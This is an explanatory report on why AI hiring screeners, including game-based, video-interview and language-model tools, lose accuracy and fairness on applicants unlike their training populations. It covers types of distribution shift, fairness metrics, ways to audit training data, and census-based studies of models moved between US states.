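# Why AI hiring systems fail on applicants unlike those they were trained on

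## How a hiring system learns, and what changes when the applicants change

An AI hiring system is software that uses a statistical model to score, rank or filter job applicants. The model learns from data about a training population, usually an employer's past applicants or current staff, but sometimes volunteers tested by a vendor. The employer then uses the model on new applicants, who may differ from the training population in age, schooling, language, country or work history. When they do, the scores can become less accurate, and a system that once treated two groups alike can begin to favour one of them.

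*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm. Vendors sell tools for every stage of hiring, but Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* identifies screening, the stage between attracting applicants and interviewing them, as the most active area and often the most consequential. When the software screens an applicant out, quite possibly no person ever reads the application.

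### From data to decision

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that sold game-based tests, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

An applicant to one of these positions played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software turned the gameplay into a long list of numbers, called features. To build a model for a client, pymetrics also needed labels, the recorded outcomes the model learns to predict. It labeled the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. It then fitted a classifier, a formula whose weights a computer adjusts until the output separates the two sets as well as possible.

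The formula gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. The output was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cut-off. The employer made the final decision, but an average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection.

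Unless the employer chose its 50 employees for their performance, the label marked only people it had already hired and kept, and the model estimated how closely an applicant resembled them. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether that resemblance predicts good work. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a score predicts what it is meant to predict.

Other screening tools follow the same steps with different features and labels. In CV ranking, a vendor may use current employees' CVs as features and their sales figures as labels. The fitted model then gives higher scores to CVs with keywords that employees with high sales tended to use. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) also lists questionnaires, chatbots and recorded video interviews as screening tools.

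HireVue, one of the largest vendors, trains its video interview models on labels that reflect job performance only indirectly. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), software transcribes the applicant's spoken answers, a language model converts the transcript into 768 numbers, and a regression model turns those into a score for a competency such as adaptability. The labels came from a team of around 60 trained raters, two or three of whom scored each answer on a five-level scale. The model's scores correlate with the raters' at 0.69 on average, so they account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings (0.69² ≈ 0.48). That figure measures agreement with the raters, not how applicants later performed at work. For its games, HireVue used traditional cognitive test results as the labels, fitting the game scores to the test results of several hundred people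 who did both.

### Screeners built on general language models

Many employers now skip these steps. They give a job description and a set of CVs to a general-purpose large language model, the kind behind popular chatbots, and ask it who is the better candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that smaller companies and government agencies in particular use these models unmodified, although business secrecy makes it hard to count how many do.

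The training population of a screener built on a language model consists of the enormous number of people who wrote its training text and those who rated its answers during later tuning. An employer cannot look up how many of them were, say, nurses with foreign diplomas. Unless someone adapts the model to the job, its developers have not fitted it to any record of how people performed in that job.

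A language model's biases also have a different origin from those of a model trained on one firm's staff. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models as screeners on more than 24,000 paired postings each. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. One employer's past hires cannot explain why the gap favoured White applicants in the 2023 model and Black applicants in some later ones.

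Castleman and colleagues tested how well these screeners recognise the stronger candidate, using pairs of CVs in which one candidate had every relevant qualification of the other and some more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many models scored 95% or less. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and larger and newer ones did better, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. But the task is easy, because real candidates seldom differ so neatly, and the researchers call a high score necessary but not sufficient. Some products are also inconsistent. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts.

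### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for everything the system receives about an applicant, and Y for the outcome that matters, here whether the person would perform well in the job. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of application and outcome occurs in a population. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X) is the mix of applications. P(Y given X) is the chance of good performance for a particular application, which a model is trained to estimate. Distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between the training population and the new applicant pool. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks students' learning, follows the standard practice of classifying shifts by which part changes. The hiring examples below use invented numbers.

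**Covariate shift** changes the mix of applicants but not P(Y given X). Suppose that 80% of a call centre's past applicants had worked in customer service, and that 60% of these turned out to be good performers, against 30% of the others. The company then opens a branch in a town where only 20% of applicants have such experience, and the same two rates hold there. The share of good performers drops from 54% to 36%, but a model that estimated both rates correctly is still correct. The danger is that the 30% estimate could be wrong, because it came from only a fifth of the old applicants and now determines the scores of four fifths of the new ones.

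**Label shift** is a change in the share of good performers among applicants, P(Y), while the mix of applications within each group, good performers and weak ones, stays the same. Suppose a firm cuts its pay and the best candidates go elsewhere, so good performers fall from 50% of applicants to 20%. As before, 70% of good performers and 20% of weak ones pass the typing test. Good performers made up 78% of those who passed in the old pool (35 out of every 45), but they make up 47% in the new one (14 out of 30). Applicants who pass are still more likely to be good performers than those who fail. But a model that still gives everyone who passes a score of 0.78 will, at a cut-off of 0.5, recommend people whose actual chance of being good performers is below one half.

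The ranking of applicants can also go wrong if the share of good performers changes by different amounts in different demographic groups, because applicants with the same score may then have different chances of performing well, depending on their group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses this case and notes that it can coincide with demographic shift, in which only the proportions of the groups change.

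**Concept shift** changes P(Y given X) itself, so the same application predicts different job performance. Suppose only 30% of a software firm's past applicants with a two-year career gap performed well, because many of them had lost their previous job over poor work. The firm then recruits through a programme for parents returning to employment, and 60% of these applicants with the same gap perform well. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y given X) is what the model has estimated. It is also hard to notice, because while comparing old and new CVs can reveal a change in the mix of applicants, concept shift may leave the CVs looking the same and become visible only once people from the new pool have done the job.

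### Overlap

All three examples depend on a condition called overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant in the new pool also appears in the training data. In symbols, wherever P(X) is above zero in the new pool, it must also be above zero in the training data.

If a hospital has only ever hired nurses with domestic diplomas, there is no overlap between its past hires and applicants who trained abroad. The model will still score these applicants, because its formula accepts any input, but no record of a similar person supports the score. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of concept shift also break down when the two populations do not cover the same cases. Nobody can say whether a foreign diploma predicts performance differently than it used to, because the hospital has no earlier data on nurses who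 had one.

What counts as a "kind" of applicant depends partly on judgement. Every applicant is unique given enough features, so the evaluator has to decide which differences could plausibly matter for the job.

### Two complaints, one word

Critics of hiring systems use the word "bias" for two faults. One is unequal error, where scores are less accurate for one group than for another. Brookings gives the example of a model that is always right about 95% of the population and always wrong about the remaining 5%. A validation study that measured only overall accuracy would report 95%.

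The other fault is inherited prejudice. The model may predict its label very well, but the label itself is biased. If managers have rated women lower than men for the same work, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will score women lower too. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) cites Amazon's abandoned CV tool, which gave women's CVs lower scores, as a case of human bias passing into software through training data.

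Comparing scores with labels for each group can expose unequal error but not inherited prejudice, because a prejudiced score agrees with a prejudiced label. HireVue uses the word "bias" in more than one sense within a single statement. In describing its rater studies, it defines bias as a difference in accuracy between demographic groups and lists gaps in scores separately, as "group differences". Elsewhere it uses the word for undue preference for traits unrelated to the job, and for unequal passing rates. It also describes its scores as highly similar to those of expert interviewers, "but without the unconscious biases". The correlation of 0.69 cannot show that those biases are absent, because it measures agreement with the raters' own judgements. HireVue's other precautions include rater training and a penalty on group differences when it fits the model. These may well reduce prejudice,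 though a narrower gap in scores does not prove that the scores are right for either group.

### Measuring fairness

Three measures recur in the debate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires that people who are actually qualified have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their group. The invented figures below show how these measures can conflict.

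| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Recommended | 50 | 45 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 25 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 50% |

In the United States, an impact ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is also statistically significant. Group B's ratio is 0.90, well above that threshold. Yet a qualified member of group B has a 50% chance of a recommendation, against 80% in group A, so the system fails equal opportunity. It recommends 45 people from group B, 20 of them unqualified, and passes over 25 qualified members of the group. Hardt and colleagues warn that this pattern can arise naturally when a group has little or no training data.

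The 0.8 threshold may soon lose its official standing. It comes from decades-old guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

The result also depends on whether positions are pooled or measured separately. Across all pymetrics positions, the system recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues measured each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The same data cannot show whether pymetrics met equal opportunity, because that requires knowing how well applicants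 would have performed, including those who were not hired.

### The evaluator's question

Each of these measures depends on both the system and the pool of applicants. Suppose the call centre's model recommends everyone with experience. In the training population, 80% of men and 80% of women have experience, so the impact ratio is 1. In the new pool, 80% of men but only 40% of women have it, so the impact ratio for women falls to 0.5. The system also no longer satisfies equal opportunity, because it recommends 89% of the men who would perform well but only 57% of the women who would. This happens even though the model is unchanged and the success rates are still 60% for applicants with experience and 30% for those without.

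A vendor's general assurance that a product is valid or unbiased therefore does little to help an employer with a new group of applicants. As Brookings notes, such claims assume that the test data match the people and circumstances the system will encounter, and in practice they rarely do. A model that passes in a city may fail in a rural area. The evaluator has to decide whether the system can be used for the particular job and applicants.

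## Finding out who the training data left out

The evaluator starts by listing every set of records used to build the system, working out who could have been included in each, and comparing those people with the new applicants. Employers rarely have the whole list, because many products combine an employer's own records with data the vendor collected elsewhere.

Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, asked people in Australia who work with hiring systems what they knew about the data behind those systems. Sheard, a legal researcher at the University of Melbourne, interviewed 23 people between March 2022 and March 2023: 18 recruiters, two careers coaches, an AI expert and two employees of a large AI developer. Thirteen of the recruiters were using or had used such systems. The study also analysed documents published by two vendors, HireVue and Sapia. Sheard found participants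 through personal networks, LinkedIn posts and personal recommendations, so the study can describe what some employers do but not how common each practice is.

Every recruiter who used an assessment system, such as an online test, had bought it off the shelf. They described two sources of training data, the vendor and their own organisation, and the AI expert said systems often combine them.

### Current employees as models of success

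Employers in Sheard's study produced their own training data by having current staff take the test. One recruiter had put "our 50 top-performing graduates through the model". Another had used everyone in a given role, such as all first-year graduates. A third described giving high performers in a call centre a behavioural assessment, using the results to build a profile of the ideal person, and interviewing only applicants who matched it. The pymetrics models also relied on current employees in this way.

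A person appears in this kind of data only if they applied, got the job and were still there on the day of the test. Each step can remove a larger share of some groups than of others. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a call centre, half of them with customer service experience. The firm hires 80 of the experienced applicants and 20 of the others. Within a year, 8 of the experienced recruits and 10 of the others leave. People without experience were 50% of the applicants and 20% of those hired, but they are 12% of the remaining staff (10 of 82). Those who left may have done good work and quit over the shift pattern, but they are missing from the model's training data.

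The staff who remain have also changed since they applied. Someone who typed 45 words a minute when hired may type 65 after a year of practice. A model trained on current staff will associate success with 65 words a minute and give a low score to an applicant who types 45, even though those employees typed at that speed when the firm hired them.

The US guidelines that contain the 0.8 threshold cover both problems. According to the Department of Labor's copy, the people in a validation study should, as far as feasible, represent the candidates normally available in the relevant labour market. The guidelines also advise employers that test current staff to consider how far the test measures skills learned on the job. The statistical reasons for this advice will still apply even if the government rescinds the guidelines.

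### Past applicants

A file of past applicants covers more people than a staff list, because it includes those the employer turned down. But it usually contains no record of how the rejected applicants would have performed, and it leaves out everyone who never applied. The evaluator can only find out who those people were by asking how the employer used to recruit. If a firm required a driving licence until last year, its old applications will include few people without one, even if the mix of ages and sexes looks right.

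Sheard expects training data to miss people who leave fewer digital traces. In Australia these probably include First Nations peoples, who on average score lower than other Australians on measures of digital inclusion. Employers also tend to have little data on staff with disabilities, and what they have is often incomplete.

Earlier screening also removes applicants from later records. One recruiter told Sheard about hiring managers who wanted to see only applicants above a set grade average. Interview records from such an employer leave out everyone below that average, but the original applications include them.

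### Interviews graded by hired raters

When the labels come from raters, the evaluator has to ask who judged the interviews as well as who gave them. HireVue's raters scored video interviews, so they could presumably hear each applicant's accent. A prejudice about accents could therefore affect the labels, even though the scoring model receives only a transcript.

Researchers at the Australian National University tested for such a prejudice by playing 30 voices to 153 listeners, all native English speakers with professional jobs and tertiary education. The listeners rated each speaker's employability on a five-point scale. Accent made no difference to the ratings of men, but women with non-Anglo accents received below-average scores. These listeners were not HireVue's raters, who receive training and hold regular discussions to keep their scoring consistent, so the result only identifies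 a prejudice that an evaluator should ask about.

Cleaning the data can also leave people out. HireVue removed answers with audio problems or too few words, and it rescored or removed answers on which its raters disagreed strongly. This makes the labels more reliable. But if hesitant speakers or people with unusual answers were more likely to have their answers removed, the cleaned data contain fewer of them. HireVue's published figures do not show whose answers it removed.

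### A vendor's pooled client data

Vendors also reuse the answers that applicants give to the vendors' clients. According to Sheard, Sapia started with BERT, a language model from Google, and adapted it using job applicants' responses to its assessments. By April 2022, it had collected more than a billion words from these responses. HireVue started with RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook adapted from BERT. According to HireVue's 2026 *AI Readiness Guide*, the company then fine-tuned the model on more than 1.5 million interview transcripts. The rated interviews were in addition to these transcripts.

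A HireVue score therefore depends on at least three groups: the people who wrote the text used to train RoBERTa, the applicants in the transcripts, and the applicants whose answers the raters scored. HireVue publishes a demographic breakdown only of the third group. HireVue says it obtains no data from third parties, but this describes its own interview data and cannot cover the text Facebook used to train RoBERTa.

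Which people appear in pooled data depends on the vendor's customers. Sheard warns that a new or small vendor may have data from only a few employers or industries, and that data from science and technology firms are likely to favour young white men. Pooling can also mix people who do different work under the same job title, so the US guidelines advise checking that combined samples are comparable in the work people actually do and how long they have done it.

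The evaluator should also list the data behind a vendor's fairness tests. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* describes a test of a tool that grades how well candidates match a job. The test, completed in March 2026, used six months of US residents' applications to Workday itself. An employer hiring warehouse staff in another country would learn little about its own applicants from this test.

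Only one participant in Sheard's study raised the problem of pooled data, asking "Who are you really comparing [a candidate] against?" Vendors do not usually disclose enough for an employer to answer that question. In *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem*, Sheard (2025) argues that training data must be representative and documented.

### What HireVue's figures show

HireVue discloses more than most vendors. Sheard used the figures in HireVue's 2022 statement, and HireVue published new ones in 2025. Both sets of figures describe the sample of rated interviews.

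| | 2022 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 78% | 75% |
| Europe | 9% | 9% |
| Asia | 5% | 7% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 6% | 5% |
| Africa | 2% | 2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | under 1% | 1% |
| White applicants | 36% | 42% |
| Hispanic applicants | 33% | 26% |
| Black applicants | 17% | 20% |
| Asian applicants | 14% | 12% |
| Over 40 | 14% | 15% |

The 2026 guide repeats the 2025 shares for race and age but lists the regions without percentages. An evaluator should check which edition a vendor has supplied, because HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026), uploaded that January, still has a 2022 copyright line and the older figures.

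Sheard points out that this mix does not resemble Australia's population, where far fewer than a third of people are Hispanic and a larger share were born overseas than in the United States. None of the four racial categories covers First Nations peoples. Sheard infers from the make-up of the data that the system is likely to be inaccurate for many groups in countries with too little training data. Sheard did not compare HireVue's scores with the job performance of Australian applicants, or measure errors in any other way.

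HireVue says it has screened its data to ensure they are "suitably diverse and representative", and the 2026 guide calls the demographic mix "a deliberate design requirement". But a sample can only represent a particular population, and a sample that suits an employer in Texas may be a poor match for an employer in Melbourne.

The figures don't fully support some of Sheard's criticisms. Sheard writes that First Nations peoples are entirely absent from the data, but HireVue's table shows only that the company did not count them separately. Sheard also lists education among the industries with no representation, but the table names only the ten largest industries, which made up about 87% of the 2022 sample, so education may be in the remainder.

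A small share can still be a large number. Australia and New Zealand's share fell slightly between the two statements, but the count rose from 1,419 to 5,083. These appear to be rated answers, not people, so the number of people is probably lower. HireVue has a separate model for each of 19 competencies. Spread evenly, 5,083 answers come to about 270 per model, which may be enough to check accuracy for the region as a whole. If 4% of the answers came from First Nations applicants, each model would have about 11 of them, too few to check accuracy for that group.

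### Comparing the records with the new applications

Published percentages describe demographic groups, but the model scores people on features such as test results or words in a CV. To compare its applicants directly with the training data, an employer therefore needs the training records or a vendor willing to run the comparison. An employer cannot make this comparison for a screener built on a general language model, because it cannot obtain the training text.

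The evaluator first processes the old and new applications with the same version of the software, so that each feature means the same thing in both sets. The evaluator then makes a separate table of features for each demographic group, because opposite changes in two groups can cancel out in a combined table. Suppose that 10% of women and 20% of men in the training data have a career gap, compared with 25% of women and 5% of men in the new pool. If each set is half women and half men, the overall share is 15% in both, and a combined table would show no change.

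Tables like these compare one feature at a time, and a new pool can differ in its combinations of features. The second step is therefore to fit a classifier that separates training records from new applications. It works as follows:

1. Mark every training record 0 and every new application 1, and remove the outcome labels.
2. Fit the classifier to a random part of the combined data. For each record it gives a number c, the estimated probability that a record with those features comes from the new pool.
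3. Apply it to the rest of the data and measure how well it separates the two sets.

The usual measure in the third step is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen new application gets a higher c than a randomly chosen training record, counting ties as half. If the two sets come from the same population, no classifier can do better than guessing, and the AUC will be close to 0.5. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the two sets perfectly.

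The individual values of c are more useful than the AUC, because they show which applicants are new. By Bayes' rule, the degree to which a kind of applicant is over-represented in the new pool is:

P(X) in the new pool ÷ P(X) in the training data = c ÷ (1 − c) × (training records ÷ new applications)

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two sets used to fit the classifier. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training records and 500 new applications from nurses, and the classifier estimates c correctly.

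| Kind of applicant | Training records | New applications | c | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic diploma, experienced | 800 (80%) | 100 (20%) | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Domestic diploma, newly qualified | 190 (19%) | 250 (50%) | 0.57 | 2.6 |
| Foreign diploma | 10 (1%) | 150 (30%) | 0.94 | 30 |

Of the 160 nurses with foreign diplomas, 150 are in the new pool, so c is 150 ÷ 160, or about 0.94, which gives odds of 15 to 1. Because there are twice as many training records as new applications, we double the odds to get a ratio of 30. This means these nurses are 30 times as common among the new applicants as in the training data, where any pattern the model has learned about them comes from ten people. If the training data contained none, c would be 1, the ratio would be infinite, and there would be no overlap for these nurses.

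With only three kinds of applicant, the evaluator could have read this from a table. The classifier becomes useful when applicants have hundreds of features and no two are identical, so it has to estimate which combinations are rare.

The AUC in this example is 0.83. A value close to 1 would mean that hardly any new application resembles a training record, so overlap fails for most of the pool. The evaluator should first check which features separate the two sets, because the classifier may be relying on something trivial, such as a new date format or a later year of graduation. If the AUC falls once those features are removed, the separation came from them. If it stays near 1 on features that matter for the job, the old data offer very little evidence about the new applicants.

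A low AUC can also be misleading. Suppose 2% of the new applicants are of a kind the training data never contained, and the other 98% match it exactly. Even the best possible classifier would have an AUC of only 0.51 (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1). The evaluator should therefore look at the applications with the highest values of c, even when the AUC is low.

HireVue uses a simpler check. It watches whether the distribution of scores moves up or down, which it says could indicate a change in the applicant population. This needs no training records, but it can miss a change in who applies if the new applicants receive a similar distribution of scores.

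### What a close match leaves open

The comparison uses applications, not outcomes, so it cannot detect concept shift, which can happen when the job itself changes. HireVue gives the example of a customer whose employees move from the office to working from home, which can change how much weight each competency should have. Applicants for the home-based job could still look exactly like those for the office job.

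Training data can also leave out a combination of traits even when each trait is well represented. Suppose the training data consist of 50 women with Anglo accents and 50 men with non-Anglo accents, while the new pool has 25 people in each of the four combinations of sex and accent. In both sets, half the people are women and half have non-Anglo accents. Yet the training data contain no women with non-Anglo accents, the only group that listeners in the ANU study marked down. HireVue's published table could not reveal this gap because it counts one trait at a time, and a simple classifier that adds up separate effects of sex and accent could not detect it either. The evaluator needs counts for each combination, or a classifier that can use combinations of features.

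Neither method can count people whose traits nobody recorded. HireVue's 2025 statement reports 99,411 ratings, but its four racial categories add up to 83,157. The published racial percentages therefore leave out about 16% of the ratings, perhaps because those applicants gave no answer or belonged to a group outside the four categories.

There is no breakdown for disability, and HireVue says it never collects protected health information. That protects applicants' privacy, but it means nobody can look up how many disabled people were in the training data. A classifier might pick up indirect signs, such as career gaps or slower play in a timed game, but it could not distinguish a disability from other causes. If an employer starts recruiting through a disability employment programme, the new applicants may match the training data in every table the vendor can supply, even if that data included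 almost no one with their disabilities.

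## Why predictions are worse for people the system has not seen

Scores tend to be less accurate for applicants who differ from the training population, for three reasons. First, training minimises average error, and errors on a small group barely change the average. Second, a flexible model can give almost any score to applicants unlike those in its training data. Third, the same feature can mean one thing in the training population and another in the new applicant pool. These causes often occur together, and collecting more records does not fix all of them.

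### A small group barely affects the average

To fit a model, a computer looks for the weights that make the errors on the training records as small as possible on average. A common measure is the average squared error, in which every record counts the same. If 95% of the records come from group A and 5% from group B, the computer minimises:

0.95 × (average squared error in A) + 0.05 × (average squared error in B)

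Suppose job performance, on some scale, equals x in group A and x + 2 in group B, where x is years of unbroken employment. Group B might be parents who have returned to work, with two useful years of experience from before the break that x does not count. Both groups have the same mix of x values. The model receives only x, so it has to use one line, x + c, for everyone. That line overrates A by c and underrates B by 2 − c, so the average squared error is:

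0.95 × c² + 0.05 × (2 − c)²

The slope of this expression is 2c − 0.2, which is zero at c = 0.1. The model therefore predicts x + 0.1 and underrates everyone in group B by 1.9. Taking group B into account improves the fit very little, lowering the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.19.

Suppose the employer sets the cut-off at 5. An applicant from group B with x = 3.5 would perform at 5.5, but the model predicts 3.6, so the system rejects them. The same happens to everyone in group B with between 3 and 4.9 years of unbroken employment. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the system recommends every qualified applicant from group A but only 73% of those from group B.

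The selection rates do not show this. The two groups have the same mix of x values, and the model treats applicants with the same value the same way, so it recommends the same share of each group and the impact ratio is exactly 1.

The line is wrong for B because performance relates to x differently in the two groups, and the model's single line follows the larger group more closely. If performance equalled x in both groups, the line would be right for B however few of its members were in the data.

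Including membership of group B as an input may only partly solve the problem. Many fitting methods penalise large weights to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Suppose the formula is already right for group A but scores members of B 2 points too low. The fitting method chooses w, the number of points to add for members of B, by minimising p(2 − w)² + λw², where p is B's share of the records and λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = 2p ÷ (p + λ). With λ = 0.05, the model adds 1.8 of the 2 missing points if B makes up half the records, but only 1 point if B makes up 5%.

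*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports a possible example of this in US census data. When a single model predicted income for all racial groups, the same score meant a different chance of a high income for people in the "Other" category than for everyone else. Adding race as a feature did not correct this, but fitting a separate model for each group did. The paper suggests that the small number of records in that category may be the reason.

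A model's overall accuracy also depends on how many people come from each group. If group B grows from 5% of applicants to half, the average squared error of the line x + 0.1 rises from 0.19 to 1.81, even though each person's score stays the same. The same arithmetic applies to recommendations. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes a favourable prediction for 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group's share of the population is π, the overall rate is 80% − 40% × π, provided the people within each group stay the same. If an employer's recommendation rate falls after it widens its recruitment, the cause may be an old gap between groups that used to affect few people.

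### Where the training data stop

Suppose now that everyone in the training data has 4, 6 or 8 years of unbroken employment, and that their performance equals x. Three models fit these records perfectly:

| Model | Prediction at 4, 6 and 8 years | Prediction at 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, x | 4, 6, 8 | 1 |
| Decision tree, which gives each applicant the average of the nearest group | 4, 6, 8 | 4 |
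| Curve, x − (x − 4)(x − 6)(x − 8) ÷ 15 | 4, 6, 8 | 8 |

An applicant with 1 year of employment passes the cut-off of 5 under the curve and fails under the other two. The training records give no reason to prefer any of the three. Choosing the straight line may seem sensible, but it is only an assumption when the training records don't include similar applicants, and an ordinary score doesn't show that it depends on that assumption.

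Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, tested a model on people outside the range of its training data, using US census data to predict who has a job. They trained it only on people aged 25 or under, as might happen if someone collected data near a university. Its predictions were correct for 66% of people in the general population, compared with 73% for a new model trained on people of all ages. The first model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so it would have treated a 50-year-old much like a 25-year-old with otherwise similar answers.

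In a second version of the experiment, the training data included all ages but too many young people. Giving more weight to the under-represented records raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. Reweighting could not have done the same for the first model, because its training data included no older people.

### The same feature with a different meaning

The obvious response to the shared line is to add more people from group B. Suppose the employer collects a balanced sample, half from each group:

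| | 5% from group B | 50% from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared line | x + 0.1 | x + 1 |
| Error for group A | overrated by 0.1 | overrated by 1 |
| Error for group B | underrated by 1.9 | underrated by 1 |
| Years needed to pass the cut-off of 5 | 4.9 | 4 |
| Years at which A performs at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Years at which B performs at 5 | 3 | 3 |

The applicant with x = 3.5 now has a predicted performance of 4.5, and the system still rejects them. It also recommends people from group A with between 4 and 5 years, who will perform below the cut-off. Balancing the sample has spread the error more evenly but has not removed it. This is concept shift, and adding people does not fix it unless the model also has data on what distinguishes the groups.

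A difference between groups need not come from group membership itself. In this example, the groups differ because x leaves out experience from before a break. If the application form asked for total relevant experience, performance would equal that total in both groups, and one line would fit everyone. An employer with performance records for both groups can use a regression to check for this kind of difference when testing the system on new applicants.

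Cai and colleagues produced the same effect with real data. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, but left education out of the data. The model was right about 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Education affects employment, so people whose other data were identical had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Because they created the problem by withholding education, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism without showing how common it is.

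The same researchers devised a way to separate the causes of a drop in accuracy when some outcomes from the new population are available. It begins with the kind of classifier described earlier for comparing applicant pools. Records that the classifier cannot confidently assign to the old or the new population represent the kinds of people common to both. The method then splits the increase in error into three parts:

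1. **Harder cases:** how much worse the model does on the shared kinds of people than on the training population as a whole, using outcomes from the old population.
2. **Concept shift:** how much its error on those shared kinds of people changes when outcomes from the new population replace the old ones.
3. **Unfamiliar people:** how much worse it does on the new population as a whole than on the shared kinds of people, using outcomes from the new population.

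In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 2,550 pairs of US states for each of three tasks, or 7,650 cases in all. The tasks were to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The loss of accuracy came mainly from concept shift and less from changes in the mix of people. The researchers say that missing variables are a common cause of concept shift in this kind of data.

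Zeng and colleagues also found that knowing the outcomes of a few local people can improve predictions. They converted each person's record into text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. In the health insurance task, further training on 32 people from the new state raised the network's score by an average of 1.2 percentage points across all moves between states, and by 5.4 points across the 500 moves with the strongest concept shift. They used another 32 local records to choose the settings. To do the same, an employer would have to hire at least 64 people from the new pool and wait to see how they performed.

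### Models moved from one state to another

Hiring records are rarely public, so much of the large-scale evidence on using a model in a new population comes from census data. The two earlier studies below show how models that predict income can behave in that situation, but their numbers do not estimate the size of the effect in hiring.

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built public datasets from the American Community Survey, a large, mandatory US survey. One task uses 10 features, including occupation, education and race, to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on data from one state and tested it on all 50. They measured its accuracy and how much the share of people it predicted to be high earners differed between racial groups.

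The researchers describe the results of using a model in a different state as "unpredictable", because accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Even after they adjusted models to remove the racial gap in the training state, a gap could still appear in another state, so passing a fairness check in one state did not guarantee passing it elsewhere. A change of year mattered less. Models trained on national data from 2014 were slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between groups stayed almost constant.

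More data did not close the gap either. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on about 50,000 records from 1994 with one trained on 1.6 million from 2018. The older model identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a difference of 11.5 points. The newer model's difference was 14.8 points (66.5% against 51.7%). The two results are hard to compare directly because the threshold for a high earner was $50,000 in both years, and far fewer people earned that much in 1994. The researchers also show that such gaps depend heavily on the threshold.

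A face recognition system with better data can approach zero errors for everyone, because a photograph usually contains enough information to identify a face. A few facts about a person do not determine their income, so a model that predicts income from those facts will make some errors however much data it has, and its design affects who bears them. The same is probably true of hiring, because job performance is also hard to determine from an application.

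In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) looked more closely at which groups the errors affect. They used 2019 data on about 1.67 million people, grouped by race as White, Black or Other. They trained a simple linear model to identify high earners in each state and Puerto Rico, then tested each model on the other 50 places. They also trained a national model and tested it in each place on records left out of its training data. For each model, they compared the racial groups on how often it missed high earners and how often it wrongly labelled low earners as high earners.

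The local models typically had larger gaps between groups than the national model. Their largest gaps were between the White and Other groups, while the national model's were between the White and Black groups. The researchers repeated the tests with models designed to be fairer. The gaps shrank overall, but local models still did worse than the national one when used outside the places where they were trained, and people in the Other group remained at a greater disadvantage than Black people. Even the fairer national model had large gaps between White and Black people in some states, including Missouri, Indiana and Arkansas.

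Models from California, Delaware and Hawaii treated the Other group unusually well. Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that this is because many people in those states belong to it. That fits Hawaii (71%) and California (34%) but not Delaware (8%). Some of the differences between states may also be due to chance. For example, Montana's data contain only 20 Black people, and the rate of missed high earners is calculated from only the high earners among them.

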